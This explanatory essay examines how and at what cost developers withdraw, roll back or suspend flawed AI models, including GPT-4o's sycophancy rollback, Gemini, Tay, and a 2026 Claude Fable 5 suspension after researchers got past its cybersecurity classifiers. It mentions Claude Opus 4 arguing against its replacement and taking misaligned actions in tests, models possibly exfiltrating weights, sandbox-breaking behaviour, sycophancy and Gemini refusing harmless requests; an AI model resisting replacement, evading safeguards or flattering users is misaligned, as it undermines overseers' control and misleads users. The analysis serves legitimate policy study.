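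Accounts differ on how much harm prompt injection has done. SC Media describes the threat as still mostly theoretical, because the best-known examples are researchers' demonstrations. It also cites a Google study that found 32% more malicious attempts on public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* notes that OWASP's 2025 report on AI agents listed plausible threats, whereas the 2026 edition lists recorded vulnerabilities and breaches. Both accounts can be right if real attacks now occur but none has yet caused a well-known disaster.

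A repair for prompt injection may never come, so operators have to decide without one which vulnerable systems to take offline. A tool that summarises public web pages gives an attacker little to steal and can do little damage. The same model with access to a company's payments may be too dangerous to run even at the lowest attack success rate that developers can currently achieve.

### Flaws that cost too much to repair

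In two well-known cases, companies abandoned repairs that may have been possible. Both cases were failures of fairness or accuracy, and neither involved an attacker.

In October 2018, Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters that Amazon had abandoned a program for rating job applicants. A team had been working on it since 2014. Amazon had trained the program on ten years of CVs sent to the company, most of them from men. By 2015, the company had realised that the program was unfair to women applying for technical jobs. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers made the program neutral towards the terms they had found, but they couldn't be sure that it wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

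Dastin's sources also said the program often recommended unqualified people, so unfairness was probably not the only reason to stop. Executives had reportedly lost hope in the project, which suggests they doubted both that a repair was possible and that it was worth paying for. In practice the two judgments are hard to separate, because a developer who doesn't know how to repair something can't estimate the cost of repairing it.

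In June 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised and kept the app available, but stopped it from using the label. Wired reported in January 2018 that searching the app for gorillas still found nothing, even in a collection that contained pictures of gorillas. The New York Times found the same in May 2023.

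Google could presumably have trained a more accurate classifier in that time. But if an app labeled a billion photos a day and a new model made this mistake only once in ten million, its labels would still insult 100 people a day, and the benefit would be that users could search for their pictures of gorillas. Removing the label sacrificed little and was certain to prevent the insult, although it didn't change whatever the model had learned.

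A company faces the same choice when the flaw is a vulnerability. It knows that the model has learned something harmful, and correcting the examples it has found doesn't show that no others remain. It has to weigh the cost of retraining, and the chance that retraining fails, against the value of the product or feature. The main difference is that an attacker searches for the remaining failures. An error that ordinary users would meet once in ten million photos could happen every time for someone who knows how to cause it, so a company can't use an average error rate to decide that a vulnerability is tolerable.

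### Open and stolen weights

A developer may have a good repair and still be unable to deliver it. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models. About a week later, as The Verge reported, someone posted the weights on the online forum 4chan for anyone to download. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it could not delete or change the copies that people already had. A company that publishes its weights deliberately loses the same control as soon as people download them.

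Ordinary software also runs on other people's computers, but vendors can often send it updates automatically, and most users want them. A file of weights works without an internet connection, so replacing it is up to the holder.

People who hold copies of the model will often want to stop using it if the flaw puts them at risk, as a backdoor or a weakness to prompt injection does. The developer can then publish a warning with the cryptographic hashes of the affected files, so that people can check whether they have one. Some holders will never see the warning, and the hashes won't identify every fine-tuned copy, because changing even one weight changes the hash. The developer also has to explain the danger without teaching attackers how to exploit the flaw.

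If the flaw is that the model will help someone build a weapon, the people most likely to misuse it have a strong reason to keep the old version. They may even learn from a warning which version to look for. The developer can ask Hugging Face and similar sites to take the model down, and companies that rent out access to it can stop. These steps make the model harder to find and may deter casual misuse, although anyone with a copy can upload it again under another name.

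The developer can also release a safer successor. If the new model is better at ordinary work, honest users will gradually move to it, and fewer products will depend on the flawed weights. This will not stop determined misusers. After a theft, the developer may not know who has the weights or whether a copy has been sold, so it may be unable to warn them.

Old copies can also help attackers break newer models. An attacker can practise unnoticed on a downloaded copy for as long as necessary, and Zingg and colleagues report that attacks developed on open weights sometimes work on other models. A successor trained on similar data may be especially vulnerable, so its developer should test it against attacks developed on the version it replaced.

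## Rollback, suspension, decommissioning and deletion

Meta could not recall LLaMA, but a developer that keeps a model on servers it controls can change or end everyone's access to it. Ways of "switching off" a model differ in who loses access, whether the model can be restored, and whether its weights are kept.

A rollback replaces the deployed model with an earlier version, so users still have a model. A suspension pauses the service, and the operator keeps the weights so that it can bring the model back. Decommissioning ends the service permanently, although the operator may still keep the weights. Deletion destroys every copy of the weights, so nobody can bring the model back.

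No users depend on a model that hasn't been released, so holding it back isn't a withdrawal. The same is true of pausing a training run. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. Such a pause delays the company, but its customers can keep using the models they already have.

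### The range of measures

Developers can also take measures short of switching a model off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts the options into five groups. The last group is shutdown, which takes four forms. The paper doesn't specify in every case who loses access or what happens to the weights, so the last three columns of the table are inferences from its descriptions.

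| Measure | Examples | Who loses access | Can the model return? | Do the weights survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block some people or groups, or admit only approved ones | Those people or groups | It never leaves | Yes |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the prompts per hour, or the number of users or applications | Anyone over the cap | It never leaves | Yes |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can take in, stop customers fine-tuning it | Everyone, but only to the feature | It never leaves | Yes, though fine-tuning may change them |
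| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes uses, cut off tools, offer a narrower version | Those who relied on that use | It never leaves | Yes |
| Shutdown: market removal | Pull the model, and perhaps earlier versions too | Everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown: powering off | Cut the power to the machines that host it | Everyone, at once | Yes | Yes, if a stored copy exists |
| Shutdown: decommissioning | Destroy the model's data, systems or hardware | Everyone | Not if every copy is gone | Not if the destruction is complete |
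| Shutdown: moratorium | Bar the model's return until independent reviewers approve it | Everyone | Only with approval | Yes |

O'Brien and colleagues use "decommissioning" to mean something close to deletion. Many companies take a model out of service but keep its weights, so a separate word for destroying the weights is useful.

Companies can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company finds that people are using its model to run a campaign against a small country's government. It cuts the number of prompts users can send per hour, but exempts approved customers such as emergency services. In another, someone leaks the weights of a rival's model, and attackers use that model to write prompts that get past a company's filters. The company considers keeping access open for approved customers, but decides the attackers could break into their accounts, so it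 withdraws the model from everyone. It then trains its detection systems against attacks from the leaked model and restores the service without changing its own model.

Limits on users work only if the developer knows who its users are. That is fairly easy for paying customers, but O'Brien and colleagues note that it is harder for people who reach the model through another company's application.

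### Rollback: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, agreeing with their doubts, feeding their anger and urging them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

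By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. The flawed version was therefore in full use for three or four days.

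OpenAI traced the behaviour to post-training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

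A developer could roll back a vulnerable model the way OpenAI rolled back its sycophantic one, although sycophancy isn't a vulnerability in the usual sense because no attacker has to exploit it. OpenAI's rollback worked because the latest round of post-training had introduced the flaw, so the previous version didn't have it. OpenAI had also already finished and tested that version. A rollback needs no further training, unlike a return to a training checkpoint.

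A rollback won't fix many of the most important flaws, because earlier versions have them too. If poisoned documents entered during pretraining, every version built on the same base model may contain the backdoor. Prompt injection also affects earlier language models, usually more severely. A rollback can even reintroduce a vulnerability that the newer version had fixed. For example, going back to the 2022 version of KataGo would make the original ring attack work again.

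Users also lose the update's improvements. OpenAI's update had included work on memory and more recent data, and the rollback removed these along with the flattery. The company said it was still testing fixes and refining its training methods. Such a rollback gives the developer time to retrain the model while users have a safer version.

### Suspending one feature: Gemini in 2024

On 22 February 2024, Google suspended the ability of its chatbot Gemini to generate images of people. Gemini had been able to generate images for about three weeks when users found that it drew people of many ethnicities where this was historically inaccurate, for instance as German soldiers of the Second World War. The chatbot continued to answer questions and generate other images.

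Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the next day that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Google's attempts to improve the system's behavior had also made it more cautious than intended, so it refused some harmless requests.

The feature stayed off for about six months, compared with four or five days in the GPT-4o affair. Google could wait that long because the rest of the chatbot still worked. At the end of August 2024, Google announced that it was bringing back images of people with a newer image model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers who wrote in English. The feature returned only after Google had changed the model behind it, but Google had also added tests and other safeguards, so the new model may not have been the whole fix.

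### Tay and Galactica

The two best-known permanent withdrawals came very soon after launch. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter, in March 2016. Users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft pulled it after 16 hours. Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft's research division, wrote that a group of people had exploited a vulnerability in Tay through a coordinated attack, and that the company would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate such attempts. A week later Tay came back online by accident during testing, and Microsoft took it down again. Microsoft released a different chatbot, Zo, that December.

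Meta's Galactica was a language model for scientists, trained on papers and reference works. Meta opened a public demo in November 2022, and users showed that the model wrote fluent, authoritative-sounding text full of false statements and invented references. Meta removed the demo after three days.

Lee left open Tay's return, and the Galactica team said that it had paused the demonstration "for now". It may become clear only later, depending on whether the model returns, whether a withdrawal was a suspension or a decommissioning. Customers deciding whether to wait or switch to another product can't rely on the developer's wording.

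Galactica also shows that a model can remain available after its service closes. Meta had published the weights, so researchers could still download and run them after the demonstration closed. Most of the people who lost access were casual visitors, who were the most likely to be misled by the false statements.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that Tay and Galactica were easy to withdraw because they were available so briefly that hardly anyone had built on them. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many other products depend on it. The two cases are therefore poor evidence of what a developer would do with a vulnerable model that businesses had used for a year.

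### Retirement and the fate of the weights

Most models are retired because of the cost and complexity of keeping them available, rather than because of a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that both grow roughly in proportion to the number of models offered to the public, so the company retires old models to make room for new ones. It also commits Anthropic to keeping the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of future models that it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists.

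Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. But according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying Claude.ai users can still use it, and developers can request access through the company's API. By the definitions above, Anthropic hasn't decommissioned Opus 3, because it is still in service for some users. Anthropic doesn't promise to keep other models available after retiring them.

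Developers have good practical reasons to keep the weights of a flawed model. Regressions are much easier to count if the old model can still run. Investigators who suspect a backdoor may want to search the model for the trigger. If someone later finds an easy repair, the developer can apply it. Anthropic also cites research on past models, the wishes of users who like a particular one, and, more speculatively, the possible welfare of the models themselves.

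Anthropic also gives a safety reason for keeping the weights. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, and when the scenario left it no acceptable way to do so, it sometimes took actions that Anthropic considered seriously misaligned. The company hopes that keeping the weights, along with training, will make such behaviour less likely, but its statement reports no test of whether the promise to keep them makes any difference.

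The argument against keeping weights is that someone may steal them. If a model could substantially help people make biological weapons, a stored copy is dangerous for as long as it exists, even if no customer can reach it. A sufficiently capable model might also copy its own weights out. Anthropic's published promise to keep weights makes no exception for a model withdrawn because it was too dangerous. I think there should be one, but only for severe harm, because deletion also destroys the evidence needed to understand what went wrong.

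Deleting a model completely is hard because the developer has to find all the checkpoints, backups and fine-tuned versions, as well as any copies that its cloud partners hold. Even then, a developer that still has the training data and code can train a very similar model for the price of another run. If the flaw was a backdoor that came from poisoned data, the developer has to delete or clean that data too. For these reasons, a regulator that orders a developer to delete a model may also order it to delete the training data.

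### Claude Fable 5: release and suspension

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the clearest case so far of a widely used model being taken out of service because of a reported vulnerability. Anthropic released it on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, the less restricted version for vetted partners. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) describes safety classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a classifier flagged a request, the system sent it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that over 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

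Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got past the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic says their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), a reconstruction for Fortune, reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted officials.

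On Friday 12 June, the administration asked Anthropic to take the model down. A source at the company told Axios that the administration called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and mentioned a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. The Commerce Department used export control law to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those employed by Anthropic. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone.

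The directive didn't mention American users, but they lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, the government's limit on users became a market removal. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8. Anthropic kept the weights of both suspended models and said from the start that it was working to restore access.

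### What the government and Anthropic say happened

The two sides disagree about how the talks went. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government then reluctantly imposed the controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have imposed them if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

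Other officials were harsher. One told Fox Business that the company's reckless response had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another said that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). Trust was already low. The Axios article reports that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had let a foreign company with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party use Mythos.

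Sources close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. They say the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5, and that Anthropic cut off the foreign company when officials asked. These accounts come mostly from unnamed people with a stake in the matter, and outsiders have no record of the calls to check them against.

The evidence about what the jailbreak unlocked is better. Fox Business reports that it opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, but Anthropic says it exposed nothing unique to that model. The company tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and some from competitors, and all of them could write the same exploit code. Several, including Opus 4.8, could also find the same vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers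 had asked the kind of questions that people defending software normally ask. She wasn't a wholly independent judge, because Anthropic had given her the report, but Anthropic named particular models in its claim, so others can test it.

The government has offered less detail. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global doesn't report what the evaluation found.

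Even if the reported jailbreak did little harm, the government had some reason to worry. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, and outsiders got past one of those safeguards within days. The next jailbreak might have unlocked something worse. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher who blamed the company's publicity. He argued that if a firm keeps presenting its product as a weapon, it should expect a government to believe it.

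Anthropic replied that if governments made every company withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. That is probably right, since nobody has built a model that resists every jailbreak. But Anthropic might still have been able to pause Fable 5 for a few days while it checked the report.

### How Fable 5 came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many specialists say is currently impossible. Fortune (2026) later reported that officials had promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic dealt with their security concerns.

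On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5, presumably because it had few users and the government knew who they were. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day.

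The repair was the new safety classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The company also says that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the new safeguards and the ones in place when the government acted, and found both extraordinarily strong.

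Users paid for the repair with more false alarms during ordinary coding, each of which got them an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8.

The return also came with conditions. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three commitments in the Commerce Department's letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them. Customers therefore can't tell from the letter what sort of jailbreak would take the model offline again.

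Anthropic has since made some of its filters less strict. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it. In tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, though the classifier still blocks professional research in areas such as virology. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that a newer version, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as strong as the previous model's.

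### A new filter in place of retraining

The argument for withdrawal is that the developer must retrain a model if no local change reliably removes its flaw. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back without retraining it. The company trained only a new classifier and reported no change to Fable 5's weights.

Retraining would have been an odd repair in this case, because the failure was in the safeguards meant to keep the public from using the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic wanted that ability in the weights, since Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model and its partners need to find vulnerabilities to defend their systems.

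Full retraining would probably have been slower too. The controls lasted 18 days, including some time spent on negotiation. A full training run for the much smaller model in the worked example takes 26 days on 10,000 chips, before any post-training or safety tests. Fine-tuning would have been quicker, but could have affected the model's other behaviour.

The case is weaker evidence that a filter can remove a vulnerability. The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report, and Peng and colleagues found that filters updated after one example of an attack block its variants less well. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks. It also says the jailbreak in this case unlocked only routine defensive work, so the episode didn't test whether a new filter would be enough after a jailbreak that gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

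Officials seem to have first asked for a model that nobody could jailbreak, but they accepted one that blocks the known method, along with its developer's promise to watch for others. If they had insisted on eliminating the flaw, they would have had to keep Fable 5 offline, and even retraining might not have satisfied them.

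## What it costs to take a deployed model offline

A longer suspension of Fable 5 would have done more harm, and Anthropic would have borne only part of it. Withdrawing a model also affects the businesses that have built products on it, the people who use those products, and the security teams that use the model to find flaws in software.

### Who bears the cost

The developer loses revenue as soon as customers can't use the model. The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, so the developer earns nothing from them on a model that is offline. Subscribers pay a regular fee instead, and the developer may have to refund them.

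A developer that takes a model offline recovers some of the lost revenue if customers switch to its other models. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) puts the price of Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models. A customer who spent $1,000 a day on text from Fable 5 would pay $500 for the same amount of text from Opus 4.8. Anthropic would lose half the revenue from that customer even if the customer found Opus nearly as useful.

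The developer also has to keep paying for computing capacity. Anthropic owes Amazon alone at least $110 billion by April 2036, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. That is about $30 million a day over ten years. A short suspension wouldn't necessarily waste this money, because Anthropic could use the chips for other models or for research. Idle capacity is a bigger problem for a developer with one main product and no other use for its chips.

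Some customers may leave for good. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers provided roughly 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can cut or cancel their spending at any time. Tom's Hardware puts second-quarter revenue at a rate of about $46 billion a year, so each of the five would provide about $2.3 billion a year on average. Losing one of them for a year could therefore cost about as much as closing the whole business for 18 days, the length of the Fable 5 suspension.

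Customers can also leave easily. According to Mint, 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Amazon sells rival models on the same platform.

Withdrawing a model can stop a business customer's application from working, because the application calls the model by name and now gets an error. A programmer can change the name in a minute, but the business then has to test the substitute for regressions and perhaps rewrite its instructions. The business may also break promises to its own customers during the outage. An insurer that has agreed to settle claims within ten days could owe compensation if the model that sorts them is offline for 18 days, and it may not be able to recover the money from the developer.

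End users can lose work or a function that keeps them safe. For instance, a blind person who uses an AI model to read medicine labels might have nobody nearby to ask when the app stops working.

Suspending a model takes a tool away from security teams, while attackers can carry on with other models. During the Fable 5 suspension, dozens of security executives signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security. They complained that the government "has taken the best models away from defenders", according to the law firm Steptoe. But if rival models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic claimed, defenders could have switched and lost little. The complaint is stronger for Mythos 5, because its vetted partners lost cyber abilities that the public version blocked.

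Adding up everyone's losses can count the same money twice. A $100 refund costs the developer $100, but the customer gains $100. If a customer moves to a rival, the rival gains the revenue that the developer loses. The loss to society as a whole is mainly work that people couldn't do, harm that the model would have prevented, and the effort of switching.

### A worked example

A simple formula gives the cost to one company:

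cost = days offline × daily loss × share not covered by the fallback + fixed cost of switching

The fallback is whatever replaces the withdrawn model, which may be another model, an older system or a human process. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company would lose $10 million a day with neither the model nor a fallback, and its fallback prevents 70% of that loss. Switching to the fallback costs a fixed $20 million, mostly for testing and software changes. Taking the model offline for 18 days would therefore cost 18 × $10 million × 0.3 + $20 million = $74 million.

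The result depends heavily on the quality of the fallback:

| Share not covered | Loss while offline | Cost of switching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| 10% | $18 million | $20 million | $38 million |
| 30% | $54 million | $20 million | $74 million |
| 50% | $90 million | $20 million | $110 million |

Without any fallback, the company would save the cost of switching but lose $180 million.

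The company also has to decide whether to switch. With 30% uncovered, switching saves $7 million a day, so it takes about three days to recover the $20 million cost of switching. If the model will return tomorrow, the company should wait. But it usually has to choose before anyone knows how long the suspension will last, so a developer that gives an honest estimate can save its customers a good deal of money.

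Real losses are less regular than those in the formula. The daily loss may rise as unfinished work piles up and contract penalties begin, or fall as staff find workarounds. The formula also leaves out damage that continues after the model is back online, such as the loss of customers.

### What the Fable 5 suspension cost

No one seems to have published a figure for what the suspension cost Anthropic or its customers. The closest measure is Anthropic's quarterly revenue. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which included almost all of the suspension, was 145% higher than in the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, after Fable 5 had returned. In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to Anthropic's models comparing poorly with OpenAI's.

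These figures suggest that the suspension did too little damage to stop the company's growth, but a smaller loss would not be visible in them. Revenue in the second quarter was about $11.5 billion, so a loss of $100 million would have been less than 1% of it.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated the suspension's effect on Anthropic by comparing its forecasts from before the suspension with new ones made on 18 June, while both models were still offline. Its central forecast of Anthropic's annual recurring revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, because Claude Code, Anthropic's fast-growing programming tool, ran on models that the order hadn't affected.

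The forecasts for bad outcomes changed more. Before the suspension, FutureSearch gave a 10% chance that Anthropic would be worth less than $750 billion 90 days after its IPO. Afterwards, it gave the same chance that Anthropic would be worth less than $627 billion. It also lowered its estimated chance of an IPO before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. FutureSearch reversed much of this change when the government lifted the controls. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November 2026, about four weeks earlier than the central forecast of 15 December.

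Fortune (2026) wrote the day after the suspension that investors could become less enthusiastic about Anthropic, since the government might continue to single out its models. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that the dispute would hurt Anthropic's valuation and that foreign customers might move to suppliers in their own countries. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in June, so there was no share price to show an immediate reaction. The Business Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion in October, up from $965 billion in May. The suspension evidently didn't deter all investors, though the valuation might have been higher without it.

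The evidence on disruption to users is mostly anecdotal. Asianet Newsable quotes Anthropic's objection to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". This number is hard to interpret because Fable 5 had been out for only three days and, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, was available to enterprise customers and paid subscribers. Probably far fewer people had come to depend on it.

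### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic told investors that it had disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers in June, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard. The company said similar government actions could happen again and seriously damage its reputation with customers and investors. Reuters had seen a draft of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, before it appeared on 26 October.

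The draft also mentions possible "material revenue losses", but this isn't evidence of what the Fable 5 suspension cost. The phrase refers to events in February, when the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the defence department named the company a supply-chain risk.

The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a separate warning from Anthropic that, if flaws appear after release, it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so the warning shows that Anthropic considers a costly withdrawal possible, but not how likely it is.

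Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. The article doesn't quote the filing for this figure, so it is best treated as a press claim. If it is correct, a flaw shared by Anthropic's newest models would threaten most of its revenue, though a flaw in only one would threaten less because the company had released several models in that time.

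Fixed costs would make a long withdrawal harder to survive. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that an amended filing of 2 November listed $895.4 billion in contractual obligations. That is about 19 years of revenue at the second quarter's rate, though some of the contracts allow cancellation. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) reports that an earlier draft put planned infrastructure spending at $518 billion or more, about 80% of which was either impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and investments in June, so it could easily survive an 18-day suspension, but a small company with similar contracts and little cash might not.

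### The removal of GPT-4o in August 2025

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 to replace it with the newly released GPT-5, not because of a vulnerability. Businesses that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface kept access, but ChatGPT users lost it without warning.

Many users complained immediately when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Some had built their work routines around the model, and others missed its warm manner and compared the change to losing a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying users would get the model back, and the company restored it the following week. Altman called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on for their work, and promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

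GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on most standard tests, so a company relying on those scores would have expected GPT-5 to replace it for almost every use. But the tests didn't measure what the users who missed GPT-4o had valued in it. Some of what they valued may have been close to a flaw, since OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter people less. A developer that withdraws a model to correct its behaviour can expect complaints from people who liked that behaviour.

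The complaints show that users who are attached to a model can pressure its developer to bring it back, but not how many people were badly affected or how much work they lost. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within days because it hadn't removed the model for safety reasons. The choice would have been harder if the model had contained a backdoor.

### How the cost changes with time in service

The longer a model stays in service, the more people use it and the more businesses build on it. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that a group of Anthropic's customers who spent $100 a year earlier would be spending roughly $900 by September 2026. An outage of every Anthropic model would therefore interrupt about nine times as much paid use by those customers as it would have a year earlier.

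The fixed cost also grows as a business builds more applications on a model, because it has to retest each one. A business that starts with two applications may have forty after three years. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, describes Claude Code as deeply embedded in the systems that companies use to test and release their software. The note estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, while the cost of switching lasts longer. PitchBook is discussing a change of supplier, however, and a company that keeps Claude Code and only changes the model underneath it has less to rebuild.

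By this standard, withdrawing Fable 5 caused little disruption, as with Tay and Galactica, because its customers had had little time to build anything with it. The same suspension a year after release could have caused far more.

The cost probably falls again once customers start moving to newer models. If Yeni Şafak's figure is right, most of Anthropic's revenue moves to new models within six months, so planned changes can't be very hard for most customers. ChatGPT users also moved away from GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would remove the model from ChatGPT again, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That is still a lot of people, because ChatGPT has so many users, and they were probably the most attached to the model.

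### Ways to lower the cost

A business can reduce its losses most directly by testing a substitute before it needs one. Suppose testing reduces the uncovered share in the worked example from 30% to 10% and the cost of an emergency switch from $20 million to $5 million. An 18-day suspension would then cost $23 million instead of $74 million, a saving of $51 million. If keeping the substitute ready costs $4 million a year, it is worth the money when the yearly chance of such a suspension is above about 8% (4/51 ≈ 0.08). Steptoe drew a similar lesson from the Fable 5 case and advised firms not to let anything critical depend on one tool or model.

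Testing has to cover the work the business uses the model for. For example, Opus 4.8 had been answering requests that Fable 5's filters blocked, but those answers are weak evidence of how well Opus would do the difficult work that customers had bought Fable 5 to do.

A contract can state when the developer may suspend a model, how much notice it must give and who pays for the disruption. Such a clause mostly moves the loss from one party to the other, but it can also reduce the total loss, because a customer who knows suspension is possible has a reason to prepare, and a developer that won't owe large penalties can act sooner. Customers may instead want terms that restrict suspension or penalize it heavily. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections.

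Developers can also withdraw a model in stages, for example by closing it to new customers, then removing its riskiest features, then moving the remaining customers to another model by a fixed date. This gives businesses time to test a substitute while the old model still works. But attackers can exploit the flaw during that time, and they can learn from the announcement that there is a flaw to look for.

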